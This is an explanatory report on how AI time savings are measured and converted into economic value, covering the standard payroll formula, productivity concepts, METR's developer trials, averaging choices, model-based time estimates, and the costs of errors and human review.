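# Turning AI Time Savings into Economic Value: Methods and Pitfalls

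## What it takes to turn minutes saved into money

Generative AI tools produce text, computer code or summaries on request. Office workers use them to draft emails, search documents and write up meetings. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults in the United States had used one for work in the previous week, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. Researchers who want to know whether the tools help often start by asking how many minutes a day a worker saves or how much faster a task goes, because time is fairly easy to ask about. Governments, firms and forecasters then convert the answers into pounds, dollars or percentage points of economic growth.

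The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) reported that AI had substantially raised productivity on certain tasks, but that its effect on the whole economy was still minimal. The report attributed this to low adoption, which is surely part of the explanation. But a lot also has to go right before time saved on a task becomes extra output.

### The usual calculation

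Most estimates of this kind rest on one multiplication:

people × minutes saved per day × working days per year × hourly pay

Suppose an organisation buys an AI assistant for 1,000 staff who each work 225 days a year, and each saves 26 minutes a day, the average that UK civil servants reported in Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). Each person saves 97.5 hours a year, or 13 working days of 7.5 hours. Across all 1,000 staff that makes 97,500 hours, which at £30 an hour comes to about £2.9 million a year.

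There is nothing wrong with the arithmetic. For £2.9 million to describe anything that happens in the organisation, though, all of the following have to be true:

1. The minutes are real. The civil servants estimated their own savings, and nobody held a stopwatch.
2. The work is as good as it was. A briefing with a wrong figure in it costs somebody time later, often somebody whose minutes never entered the average.
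3. Every licence holder gains equally. The multiplication credits 26 minutes a day to all 1,000 people, including those who never open the tool.
4. The freed time produces something. Twenty-six minutes that arrive in scraps of two or three may go into extra casework or into a longer lunch.
5. Staff would have done the tasks anyway. A manager who gets a summary of a 60-page document that she would otherwise have ignored has not saved the two hours it takes to read.
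6. An hour is worth its wage. The £30 is what the employer pays, and what an hour of work brings in can be more or less than that.
7. The gains add up across people. If twenty caseworkers draft decisions faster and one lawyer has to approve them all, the lawyer's queue grows and the number of decisions stays where it was.

The formula multiplies its factors, so small shortfalls compound. If four factors are each 80% of their assumed value, the total falls to 41% of the original estimate, from £2.9 million to £1.2 million. Some factors can also exceed their assumed value, so the headline figure is not a reliable upper limit. A complete calculation for an organisation has to include a number for each factor.

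### What the words mean

A task is a piece of work with a recognisable result, such as a letter, a set of minutes or a repaired piece of code. Where one task ends and the next begins is a matter of judgement, and METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, points out that economics has no standard way of dividing time into tasks. This makes it easy to apply a measured speedup too broadly. An assistant may turn supplied notes into a memo five times faster than a person could, but that doesn't mean everything under the heading "prepare reports, memos and letters" goes five times faster.

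The time saved on a task is the time it would have taken without AI minus the time it took with AI to get a usable result. Writing the request, waiting, checking and correcting all count as time with AI. If a letter used to take 30 minutes and now takes 5 minutes to generate and 10 to correct, the saving is 15 minutes, not 25.

The first term in that subtraction is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the AI tool. It can't be observed directly, because the same person can't write the same letter for the first time both with and without the tool. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book*, the UK government's handbook on evaluation, describes how evaluators estimate it using a group or period that the change did not affect.

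Labour productivity is output, the goods and services people produce, per hour worked. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) gives the example of a small bakery. In a day, a baker works eight hours and a sales assistant seven. They produce and sell 600 loaves, so labour productivity is 600 ÷ 15, or 40 loaves an hour. If a loaf sells for £1 and uses 50p of flour, electricity and other bought-in supplies, the bakery's value added is 50p a loaf, or £300 a day. Gross domestic product (GDP) is roughly the total value added by everyone in a country.

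Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined (capital is buildings, machines and other lasting equipment), and it can change quite differently from output per hour. When the bakery adds a second shift, output doubles to 1,200 loaves while hours rise from 15 to 27, so labour productivity rises by about a tenth, to 44.4 loaves an hour. Total factor productivity rises more than twice as much because both shifts use the same premises.

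Welfare is the broadest of these terms. HM Treasury's *Green Book* (2026), the government's guide to appraising spending, uses "social value" for much the same thing, covering financial returns and everything that affects people's wellbeing, health and security. GDP is a poor guide to welfare, and the UN Statistics Division notes that compilers of national accounts routinely warn of this.

### One time saving, four outcomes

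The distinctions matter because the same saving can raise some of these quantities and leave others unchanged. Suppose ten people in an office each work eight hours a day and answer 40 letters a day, at 12 minutes a letter. An AI assistant cuts the time per letter by 20%, to 9.6 minutes, with no loss of quality. The 400 letters that used to take 80 hours now take 64. The staff and their employer decide how to use the other 16 hours.

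| What happens | Letters a day | Hours at work | Letters per hour | Change in total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 400 | 80 | 5 | – |
| Staff go home early on full pay | 400 | 64 | 6.25 | about +16% |
| Staff answer more letters | 500 | 80 | 6.25 | +25% |
| Employer cuts two of the ten posts | 400 | 64 | 6.25 | about +16% |
| Staff slow down at their desks | 400 | 80 | 5 | none |

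(The last column supposes that wages make up two-thirds of the office's costs, that the building and equipment stay the same, and that the tool is free.)

Output rises only if staff answer more letters, and only if there are 100 more a day worth answering. GDP then rises too. If staff go home early instead, they are better off but their employer is not. GDP does not change, and labour productivity rises only if somebody records the shorter hours. The ONS guide counts more leisure as one form of a higher standard of living. Staff who slow down at their desks also gain something. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) calls this on-the-job leisure and observes that it raises welfare but not productivity.

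Cutting two posts is the only outcome that lowers the office's spending. For the economy as a whole, output grows only once the two people find other work, and they may well be worse off in the meantime. HM Treasury's *The Government Efficiency Framework* (2025) separates savings that could directly reduce spending, which it calls cash-releasing, from other savings. Its example of a saving that is not cash-releasing is a new IT system that lets ten staff handle 150 customer queries an hour instead of 100. The benefit has a money value, but the budget stays the same. Managers could instead have kept to 100 queries an hour and cut the budget, and the framework treats this as a choice between two uses of the same improvement.

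Official figures would miss all of this in parts of the public sector. Public services mostly have no market price, so statisticians count activities where they can and otherwise assume that output grows as fast as inputs. The ONS made this assumption for all of policing and defence and for parts of health and social care, which together accounted for 41% of public service output in 2017. A police force whose staff write reports in half the time shows no productivity gain under this method, whatever they do with the hours saved.

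### Trials and surveys

Estimates of the time saved come mostly from two kinds of study. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign workers to get the tool or go without it, then compare the two groups. Because chance decides who gets the tool, the groups should be alike on average in skill, workload and enthusiasm, so the researchers can credit the difference in results to the tool. This method suits AI well because software access is easy to switch on and off. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* lists several things an employer could randomise: who gets access, when they get it, or who receives training and encouragement to use a tool that everyone already has.

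In a self-report survey, researchers ask people who already use AI to estimate how much time it saves them. The US survey behind the adoption figure above asks users how many additional hours they would have needed last week to complete the same amount of work without generative AI. Bick, Blandin and Deming publish the resulting series in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, with answers in brackets from less than one hour to more than four and non-users counted as zero. A survey like this is cheap and can cover a whole country, but its weakness is that users have to estimate how long their work would have taken under conditions they did not experience that week.

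### A time saving, a speed-up and a share of hours

Suppose an AI tool cuts the time a task takes by 50%, which is a 100% increase in speed. If the task used to take four hours of a 40-hour week, it now takes two, which saves 5% of the worker's week. All three percentages correctly describe the same change, but multiplying payroll by 50% or 100% instead of 5% overstates the savings by a factor of ten or twenty.

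Further speed-ups on a small task soon save little more time, because the savings can't exceed the time the task takes. At five times the original speed, the same worker frees 3.2 hours a week. A tool that did the task instantly would free four, leaving the other 36 hours of the week unchanged.

Extra output needs one more step. The work that used to fill 40 hours now takes 38. If the worker spreads the two freed hours over all of her tasks in the old proportions, her output grows by a factor of 40 ÷ 38, which is a rise of 5.3%. In general, if a tool multiplies speed by β on tasks that fill a share s of working time, output grows by the factor

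1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/β)

Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, derives this as the lower bound for a worker who allocates time sensibly. It applies when the tasks are useless without one another, as with a report that needs both the analysis and the writing. If more of the fast task can make up for less of the slow ones, the worker gains more by shifting time towards it. The same halving on 10% of the week then yields 7.2% or 10% under two intermediate assumptions about how easily tasks substitute for each other. Estimates of output can therefore be wrong by a factor of two even when everybody agrees on the hours saved.

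The American survey shows how much the measures can differ. In the first half of 2026, workers used generative AI during about 6.3% of all work hours and reported savings equal to about 2.2% of hours. For every 1,000 hours worked, they used AI in 63 and saved 22. If all the savings came from the assisted work, that work would have taken 85 hours without AI. That is a time saving of 26% on the assisted work and a speed-up of 35%, close to the 33% that St. Louis Fed economists calculated from their 2024 data. A press release could lead with any of these four percentages, but only the 2.2% measures the time saved as a share of all work hours.

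The percentage of time saved also depends on whose hours are counted. In the same survey in November 2024, the estimated saving was 5.4% of hours among people who had used AI that week and 1.4% among all workers. The economists later revised their 2024 results after changing the order of the questions. An employer who applies the users' figure to the whole payroll overstates the saving nearly fourfold.

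### Errors in both directions

Most of the traps so far make an estimate too high, but counting only minutes can make it too low, because some of AI's benefits don't save time. Suppose a planning officer spends six hours on a report both before and after she gets an AI assistant, but now compares the application with forty past decisions instead of ten. Her report is better even though she has saved no time. In the Copilot trial, a civil servant with dyslexia described being able to write in a more refined tone, which is worth something to him and his readers however long the email took.

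Work that nobody did before AI can make an estimate too high or too low. The UK government's evaluation guidance warns that a baseline is hard to set where AI enables entirely new activities. For example, a policy adviser comes across a long report in French, which she can't read, and an AI assistant translates it in two minutes. A human translator would have needed six hours, so a comparison with doing the same job without AI gives a saving of almost six hours, worth about £180 at £30 an hour. A comparison based on the tasks she did last year gives no saving, because translation was not among them. The translation's value to her employer depends on what she would have given up to get it. If she would have given up half an hour of her day, it is worth £15.

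## Measuring how much time was saved

Researchers measure time saved by asking workers, timing them, reading software logs, or having an AI model estimate from a record of the work how long a person would have needed. The methods differ mainly in how they determine the time the work would have taken without AI.

| Method | Source of the time without AI | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
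| Asking workers | The worker's guess | The whole job, including work away from a screen | Whether the guess is right |
| Timing workers in a trial | Tasks or people that chance assigned to go without AI | Hours actually spent, until the clock stops | People and tasks that stay out of the trial |
| Reading software logs | An earlier period, or people who don't use AI | Thousands of people over months or years | Thinking, meetings and the worth of the output |
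| Model estimates | The model's guess | A wide range of real tasks | Everything outside the record it reads |

### Asking workers

Surveys are cheap and can cover parts of a job that no software records. METR, which surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 about how AI had changed the speed and value of their work, recommends surveys for such reasons. But it warns that people struggle with complicated questions about quantities, such as how long their work would have taken without AI.

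The wording of questions matters too. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, points out that positively framed questions can hide bad outcomes. A developer who disagrees that "the tool makes me faster" might be slowed down by it or might see no difference. People may also like a tool that saves them little time. Of the 2,898 engineers in *Beyond the Commit* (2026), 86% were satisfied with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, but about 60% reported saving less than an hour.

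In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well people judge the time an AI chatbot saves on small tasks, such as naming five Olympic medallists. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without the chatbot. The researchers timed another group doing them.

| Average per task | Without AI | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
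| Measured | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted fairly accurately how long the tasks would take without AI, but they underestimated how long they would take with it. Just writing the request took 48.7 seconds, longer than they had predicted for the entire task. On the easier tasks, using the chatbot added ten seconds. Practice didn't help, since people assigned to use AI came away with a less accurate idea of how much time it saved. Typing takes up an unusually large part of a one-minute task, so an error this large is unlikely on a report that takes all afternoon. But a trial of software developers had already found an error in the same direction on longer work.

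### Reading software logs

Logs don't depend on anyone's memory, but they usually record what people produced rather than how many hours they worked, so researchers need a stand-in for time. *Evolving with AI* (2026) used the number of characters developers typed, which grew faster among AI users than among other developers. A measure of this kind rises when an assistant produces forty lines of code where twenty would do, even though nobody has gained anything.

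Estimates can differ several-fold depending on what is counted. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, lists a 2025 data set of logs from about 10,000 developers in which AI use was associated with 21% more completed tasks and 98% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Developers can split one piece of work into several pull requests, so the 98% may partly reflect smaller pull requests rather than more work. It's also unclear from the logs whether the keenest programmers adopted AI first, in which case they may already have been producing more.

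### METR's early-2025 trial

Timing the work gives better evidence, provided that people are randomly assigned to work with or without AI. The simplest design gives everyone the same task. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) did this with 96 Google engineers in *How much does AI impact development speed?* and found that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. The comparison is clean, but a single task is weak evidence of how much time AI saves in the rest of an engineer's week.

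METR's researchers let developers bring their own work instead. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who contribute to large open-source projects, meaning software whose code is public. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. Between February and June 2025 the trial ran as follows:

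1. Each developer listed real issues to work on, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.
2. A simulated coin flip decided, issue by issue, whether the developer could use AI.
3. When they could, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They were free to ignore it.
4. After finishing, they reported the hours they had spent, including time on changes that a reviewer asked for.

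The developers defined the issues before the coin flip, so AI couldn't appear to save time just because developers split their work into smaller issues when using it. They completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Issues took 19% *more* time when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from 2% to 39% more.

Beforehand, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%, an error of about 40 percentage points. Outsiders were further off, with 34 economists predicting a 39% reduction and 54 machine-learning experts predicting 38%.

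The developers could predict reasonably well which issues would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. But they misjudged how much difference AI made, which is a problem for surveys that ask people to estimate that difference.

Developers in the trial also reported their own hours, but reporting how long a task took is far easier than estimating how long it would have taken otherwise. The researchers also had screen recordings. They labelled what developers were doing at intervals of about ten seconds and used 84 hours of the recordings for analysis. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing requests, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They were also idle for somewhat more of the time. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

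Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their projects and the projects' size. They warned against applying the result to small new projects, unfamiliar code or better tools. The models in the trial are now several generations old, so the 19% figure is out of date. The developers' misjudgement matters more today because many current estimates of time saved come from asking users.

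### The late-2025 follow-up

In August 2025 METR started a second trial with a similar design. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and the data covered more than 800 tasks. METR published the results in February 2026.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
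| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so the figures are consistent with anything from a modest slowdown to a substantial saving. METR worried more about the work that never entered the trial. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their tasks without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

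A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if participants leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time on four of them and saves 5% on the other six, which saves 4.6 of the 20 hours, or 23%. If she leaves the first four tasks out of the trial, it measures a saving of only 5%.

Developers left some tasks unfinished after the tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish the tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them.

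Time measurements had also become less reliable, because by late 2025 many developers used AI agents, programs that work through a task on their own. Say a developer starts an agent on one bug at 10:00, works on a second bug until 10:40, then spends ten minutes checking the agent's work. If she reports 50 minutes for the first bug and 40 for the second, she has recorded 90 minutes of work in 50 minutes. Reporting only the ten minutes of checking for the first bug would leave out any time she spent giving the agent instructions. METR's first trial let developers work on several issues at once, but its design treats each issue as having its own time.

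METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. It considers its estimates a likely lower bound because the people and tasks missing from the data are those for which developers expected AI to help most. This assumes that AI tended to help more where developers expected it to, which the first trial gives some reason to doubt.

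The data allow a partial check. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blogger writing as TFD (2026) found a saving of 6% across the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour and 5% on the rest, so they seem to have had some idea of where AI would help. The largest estimate for any one developer was 25%. TFD estimated an overall saving of about 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the top of the observed range. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour large savings and gave no margins of error, so the 20% indicates how much selection might have hidden and is not a corrected result.

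### Three ways to average

Even with perfect timing, researchers have to turn many tasks into one number. Suppose a worker does two tasks, and somehow we know how long each takes both ways:

| Task | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 2.0 |
| Report | 120 minutes | 60 minutes | 0.5 |
| Total | 130 minutes | 80 minutes | 0.62 |

There are three common ways to summarise this table:

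- The mean of ratios adds the two ratios and divides by two. That gives 1.25, so AI appears to add 25% to the time.
- The geometric mean ratio multiplies the ratios and takes the square root (with *n* tasks, the *n*th root). That gives 1.0, so AI appears to make no difference.
- The ratio of means divides the average time with AI by the average time without it, which is the same as dividing the totals. That gives 0.62, so AI saves 38%.

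All three figures are correct, but only the last gives the total time saved, because 38% of 130 minutes is about 50 minutes, which is what the worker gained. The other two give the email as much weight as a report that took twelve times as long.

The choice changes METR's result as well. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalysed the 246 issues from the early-2025 trial and got these increases in time:

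| Summary | Adjusted for forecast difficulty | Unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean ratio | +19% | +23% |
| Ratio of means | +24% | +34% |

The adjustment is needed because the issues in the AI group happened to be slightly longer. Developers had forecast an average of 116 minutes for those and 106 for the others. The gap between 19% and 24% arises because times varied more when AI was allowed, and a few very long issues raise total hours more than they raise the geometric mean. METR's headline used the geometric mean, which a standard regression on the logarithm of time produces. For the returning developers in the later trial, switching from the geometric mean to total hours changes the saving from 18% to 25%.

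The table omits the mean of ratios because it can't be calculated from METR's data. Developers did each issue only once, either with AI or without, so no issue has its own ratio. For the same reason, the data can't show how often AI helped. Lijo calculates that AI could have saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of issues.

Anyone who plans to multiply a saving by hours or wages should use the ratio of means. Lijo recommends it too, and suggests Poisson pseudo-maximum likelihood regression, which adjusts for differences between tasks without taking logarithms. The geometric mean is still useful for describing a typical task, especially when one very large job would otherwise dominate the total.

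### Having a model estimate the time

Trials are slow, and they get more expensive as working without AI becomes more unpleasant. Some researchers now ask an AI model to estimate the time saved instead. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sampled 100,000 conversations from its chat service. For each one, Claude estimated how long a professional would have needed without AI and how long the user had taken with it. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%. Anthropic then extrapolated from this figure to the whole US economy.

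Anthropic tested how well Claude could estimate the time needed for 1,000 software tickets, which are short descriptions of programming jobs. Developers had logged how long each job actually took. Anthropic measured the rank correlation between the estimates and the actual times, which is 1 if both put the jobs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates scored 0.44. The developers' own estimates scored 0.50, but the developers knew the code, while Claude saw only a title and a description.

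That is a good result for ranking tasks, but the percentage of time saved also depends on the size of the estimates. Suppose a task takes 10 minutes with AI and would have taken 30 without it. The true saving is 67%, but if Claude estimates the unaided time at 60 minutes, the estimated saving is 83%. Doubling every estimate would leave the rank correlation unchanged at 0.44. The tickets also don't record how long people take with AI, so they can test only the estimates of unaided time.

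Claude's time estimates also tended to be too high for short jobs and too low for long ones. This would tend to overstate savings for a firm that uses AI mostly for quick emails and understate them for one that uses it for week-long projects. Overall, Anthropic found that Claude was more likely to guess too high.

The most serious limitation is that Claude sees only the chat, not the work users do outside it. In one of Anthropic's examples, users got curriculum materials in 11 minutes that Claude estimated would take 4.5 hours without AI, a saving of 96%. If a teacher then spends an hour checking the materials and adapting them for her class, the saving falls to 74%. Anthropic acknowledges that its figures may overstate current savings for this reason. Claude can also fail at the task. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) found in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that Claude's success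 rate fell as the estimated human time rose, so the conversations that seem to save the most time are also the most likely to have saved none.

METR used a version of the method that better measures the time people spend with AI. It analyzed 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff, who used the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. Each ten-minute window in which a person typed something counted once, as ten minutes of work, even if several agents were running. This avoids the double counting in the earlier example, but the total can still be too low because it leaves out time such as a half hour a developer spends reading an agent's code without typing.

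An AI judge then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts. Across the seven people, the estimated unaided time was 1.5 to 13 times the time they had spent. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound. It had only 34 human estimates to check the judge against, and the judge's estimates were usually longer, typically off by a factor of two or three. The human estimates were guesses about work done with AI, so they share some of the problems of a survey.

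Agreement between models doesn't show that their estimates are accurate either. Epoch AI, a research group, had three models estimate how long code changes in a public OpenAI project would have taken a person without AI. The models ranked the changes in almost the same order, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but on the median change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Similar answers to a rephrased question are also weak evidence of accuracy, because a model can be consistently wrong. In *AgentTime* (2026), replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" changed the estimates by about 3%.

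*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) is a step further removed from observed work. It has a model play a worker in an interview with a labour economist, break a task into steps and estimate how many minutes a chatbot would save on each. This method can cover occupations for which there are no transcripts, but it never times any actual work.

Model estimates are useful for comparing tasks or following a trend, which is how Anthropic recommends using them. When time saved is converted into money, they are best treated as a generous upper estimate until someone has checked them against timed work of the same kind.

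### Choosing the baseline

Work done without AI used to be an obvious baseline. Many professionals now use AI, so a new tool may replace an older AI tool rather than manual work.

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 220 professional tasks from GDPval, a set of tests that OpenAI built from real work in 44 occupations. Each task also had two human versions for comparison, one by an expert working alone and one by an expert using Claude. The recorded times for both included preparation and checking. For experts using Claude, they also included time spent writing prompts, waiting and making corrections.

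The assisted experts took about 23% less time than the unaided experts. GLM 5.2, an openly available model that did the tasks without human help, equalled or beat the assisted experts' work about half as often as the unaided experts' work. The researchers credited the model with a time saving only when it won or tied, so the experts' faster work and the model's fewer wins and ties both lowered its score. Its time saving per joule of energy was 65% lower against assisted experts than against unaided ones, and its net dollar value per joule was 70% lower.

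The energy was the same in both comparisons, so the time saving also fell by 65%, from 1.64 hours per task to a little over half an hour. Even that overstates the saving, because it leaves out the time a person would need to check the model's work.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A ministry that asks how much time AI has saved its staff since 2022 should compare with unaided work. An employer deciding whether to buy a new agent for people who already have an assistant should compare with assisted work. Savings from two tools can't be added together if both are measured against unaided work. Suppose a memo takes 60 minutes by hand, 46 with the current assistant and 20 with a new agent. Compared with working by hand, the assistant saves 14 minutes and the agent saves 40. Adding these gives 54 minutes, but the staff have gained only 40, of which the agent accounts for 26.

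### Signs of a weak measurement

A reader can often spot a poor figure from a press release or the first pages of a study. These are the main things to look for:

- Nobody timed the work. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) reports a 94% saving on labelling 150 interview transcripts. Human experts took 450 minutes. The 25 minutes for the AI tool come from assuming ten seconds of clicking per transcript.
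- The clock stops at the first draft. The same calculation leaves out checking, on the grounds that both methods need it. Adding one minute of checking per transcript to each side would leave the minutes saved unchanged but cut the saving from 94% to 71%.
- The study doesn't define "faster". *CHORUS* (2026), a trial of a tool for translators, reports 33.8% faster work but also gives the geometric mean time ratio, 0.662. A reader can therefore work out that the tool cut time by about a third, which is a 51% increase in speed. Many claims give only the percentage.
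- The sample is too small for the claimed effect. Lijo estimates that METR's first trial could reliably detect only effects of about 25% or more, and that an effect of 10% would have needed around 1,350 issues. A 5% saving from a dozen volunteers is mostly noise.
- The study doesn't report who dropped out or which tasks people withheld. In METR's follow-up this probably made AI look less useful. A company that surveys only its enthusiastic users will get the opposite error.
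- The measure is something AI produces cheaply, such as lines of code, characters or documents.
- The baseline is missing. "Saves 40 minutes" could mean compared with working by hand, with last year's assistant or with a guess by the model that did the work.

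## Counting checking, errors and changes in quality

A measured time saving can be wrong if timing stops before the work has been checked and corrected. Lijo gives the example of two analysts, each writing a one-page brief with figures from three companies' accounts, which takes 90 minutes by hand. Both start from the same AI draft. The first checks it against the accounts, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second reads the draft and submits it after six minutes without checking the figures.

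If timing stops when each analyst hands over the brief, the first has saved 56 minutes and the second 84. The second analyst saved the extra 28 minutes by skipping the checking. The second analyst's brief still contains the two wrong figures, so it isn't yet fit to use, and whoever finds them will have to spend time that the timing left out.

### Pricing an undetected error

Lijo recommends reporting two numbers together:

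- The share of time saved is 1 − (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI).
- The extra rate of undetected errors is the share of finished pieces that contain an error when people use AI, minus the share when they don't.

An error here is anything the person who asked for the work would send back. An auditor should look for errors in the finished work of both groups without knowing who used AI. People also make mistakes without AI, and the second number is negative if AI catches more errors than it introduces.

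Sometimes the two numbers settle the matter. In one writing experiment that Lijo cites, people with AI took 40% less time and got grades 18% higher. But when a tool saves time and lets more errors through, the verdict depends on what an error costs. If each undetected error later takes *c* minutes to deal with, then

net saving per task = minutes saved per task − (extra errors per task × *c*)

Setting the net saving to zero gives the cost at which the tool stops paying:

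break-even defect cost = minutes saved per task ÷ extra errors per task

Suppose a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks. The break-even defect cost is 18 ÷ 0.03, or 600 minutes per error, which is £300 at £30 an hour. Over a hundred tasks the tool saves 1,800 minutes, so it saves time overall if each of the three errors takes less than ten hours to fix. A wrong room number in a meeting invitation costs much less than £300, but a wrong dose on a prescription can cost much more.

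The test is reversed for a tool that is slower but more accurate. Such a tool is worth using only if an error costs more than the break-even amount. Some national forecasts discount time savings by the model's success rate, but this does not replace either calculation, because an unnoticed error can cost far more than the time spent on the task.

The comparison needs the average time lost per error, which can be far from the typical time. If 99 of every 100 errors take 20 minutes to fix and the other starts a dispute that takes 1,000 hours, the average is about 620 minutes. The tool in the example would then take up more time than it saves.

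The extra error rate is also hard to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 8%, researchers would have to audit more than 1,000 pieces of work in each group. METR's early-2025 trial had 246 issues across both groups. If the data are consistent with anything from one to five extra errors per hundred tasks, the break-even in the example could range from 1,800 minutes down to 360.

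### Consultants on a task chosen to defeat the model

Lijo applies the calculation to an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The researchers deliberately chose a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but GPT-4 handled badly. Some of the consultants also got an overview of how to write good prompts.

| Group | Average time | Correct answers | Time saved | Extra wrong answers per 100 | Break-even defect cost |
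|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 37.7 min | 84.5% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 min | 70.6% | 18% | 13.9 | 49 min |
| GPT-4 and prompting overview | 26.2 min | 60.0% | 30% | 24.5 | 47 min |

Judged by time alone, the prompting overview was a success. But the consultants who received it were wrong 40% of the time.

The break-even of about 48 minutes is slightly longer than the whole task took by hand. So if someone could spot every wrong answer without spending any time on checking, and a consultant then redid the task, using GPT-4 would still produce a small net saving. That saving would disappear if a client had already acted on the wrong answer.

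These figures are for an early model on a task picked because the model failed at it, so they don't measure how often AI misleads consultants now. On tasks GPT-4 could do, consultants who used it were 25% faster and their work scored higher. It also isn't clear why so many errors got through. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have seen little reason to check carefully in an experiment with no real client.

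### How much checking is worth doing

Checking also takes time, and Lijo works out when another minute of it stops being worthwhile. Suppose it takes five minutes on average to find an error if there is one, ten minutes to fix it, and 600 minutes to deal with the consequences of missing it. Each extra minute of checking has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding an error that is there, and finding it saves 590 minutes. Another minute therefore saves time on average as long as the chance that the draft still contains an error is above 5 ÷ 590, or 0.85%.

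A careful worker stops checking when the chance of a remaining error falls to 0.85%, however good the original draft was. Reaching that level takes about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts contain an error, and less than one minute if 1% do. So in this model, better AI at first shortens the checking but leaves the finished work as accurate as before. Accuracy improves only when the AI's own error rate falls below 0.85%, at which point the worker can skip checking. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, an organisation would need to audit about 350 drafts and find no errors.

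However, workers don't know the error rate and can easily misjudge it. If 10% of the AI's drafts contain an error, a worker who overestimates its reliability tenfold spends about 12 minutes less on each task. But that worker loses 33.5 minutes per task once the time later lost to the errors is included.

Lijo tested how the stated error rate affects checking, using an AI model as the checker. The model reviewed 40 briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure, and its instructions set the loss from a missed error at 600 minutes. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the model let no wrong figures through. When they gave a rate of 3%, it did about 21 minutes less checking per brief, assuming three minutes per look-up, and 22.5% of the finished briefs were wrong. Checking less would have saved time overall only if each missed error lost less than about 95 minutes, far below the 600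 in the instructions. One AI model following written instructions is weak evidence about people, but the experiment shows how a false belief about reliability can produce an apparent time saving.

### Review time as a limit on speed-up

Even when a model makes few errors, somebody usually has to read its work, and speed comparisons can leave out that time. *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of its GDPval set of professional tasks, reported that leading models were "roughly 100x faster" than experts. It also explained that this figure covered only the models' running time, not human oversight or the work of putting the results to use.

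Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, estimated what happens when an expert reviews the draft and redoes the task if the draft isn't good enough. For GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, the calculation runs as follows:

1. An expert takes 404 minutes to do the average task alone, according to the experts' own reports.
2. GPT-5 produces a draft in about 4.5 minutes, which is 90 times faster.
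3. An expert takes 109 minutes to review the draft.
4. The draft is good enough 39% of the time, which is how often graders preferred it to the expert's work. In the other 61% of cases the expert does the whole task by hand.

The average total is 4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404), or 360 minutes, so the expert works 1.12 times as fast as before. If the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the average falls to 113.5 ÷ 0.39, or 291 minutes, and the speed-up rises to 1.39. These speed-ups save 11% and 28% of the expert's time, whereas a 90-fold speed-up would save 99%.

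| Model | Win rate | Model's running time only | One draft, then redo | Repeated drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
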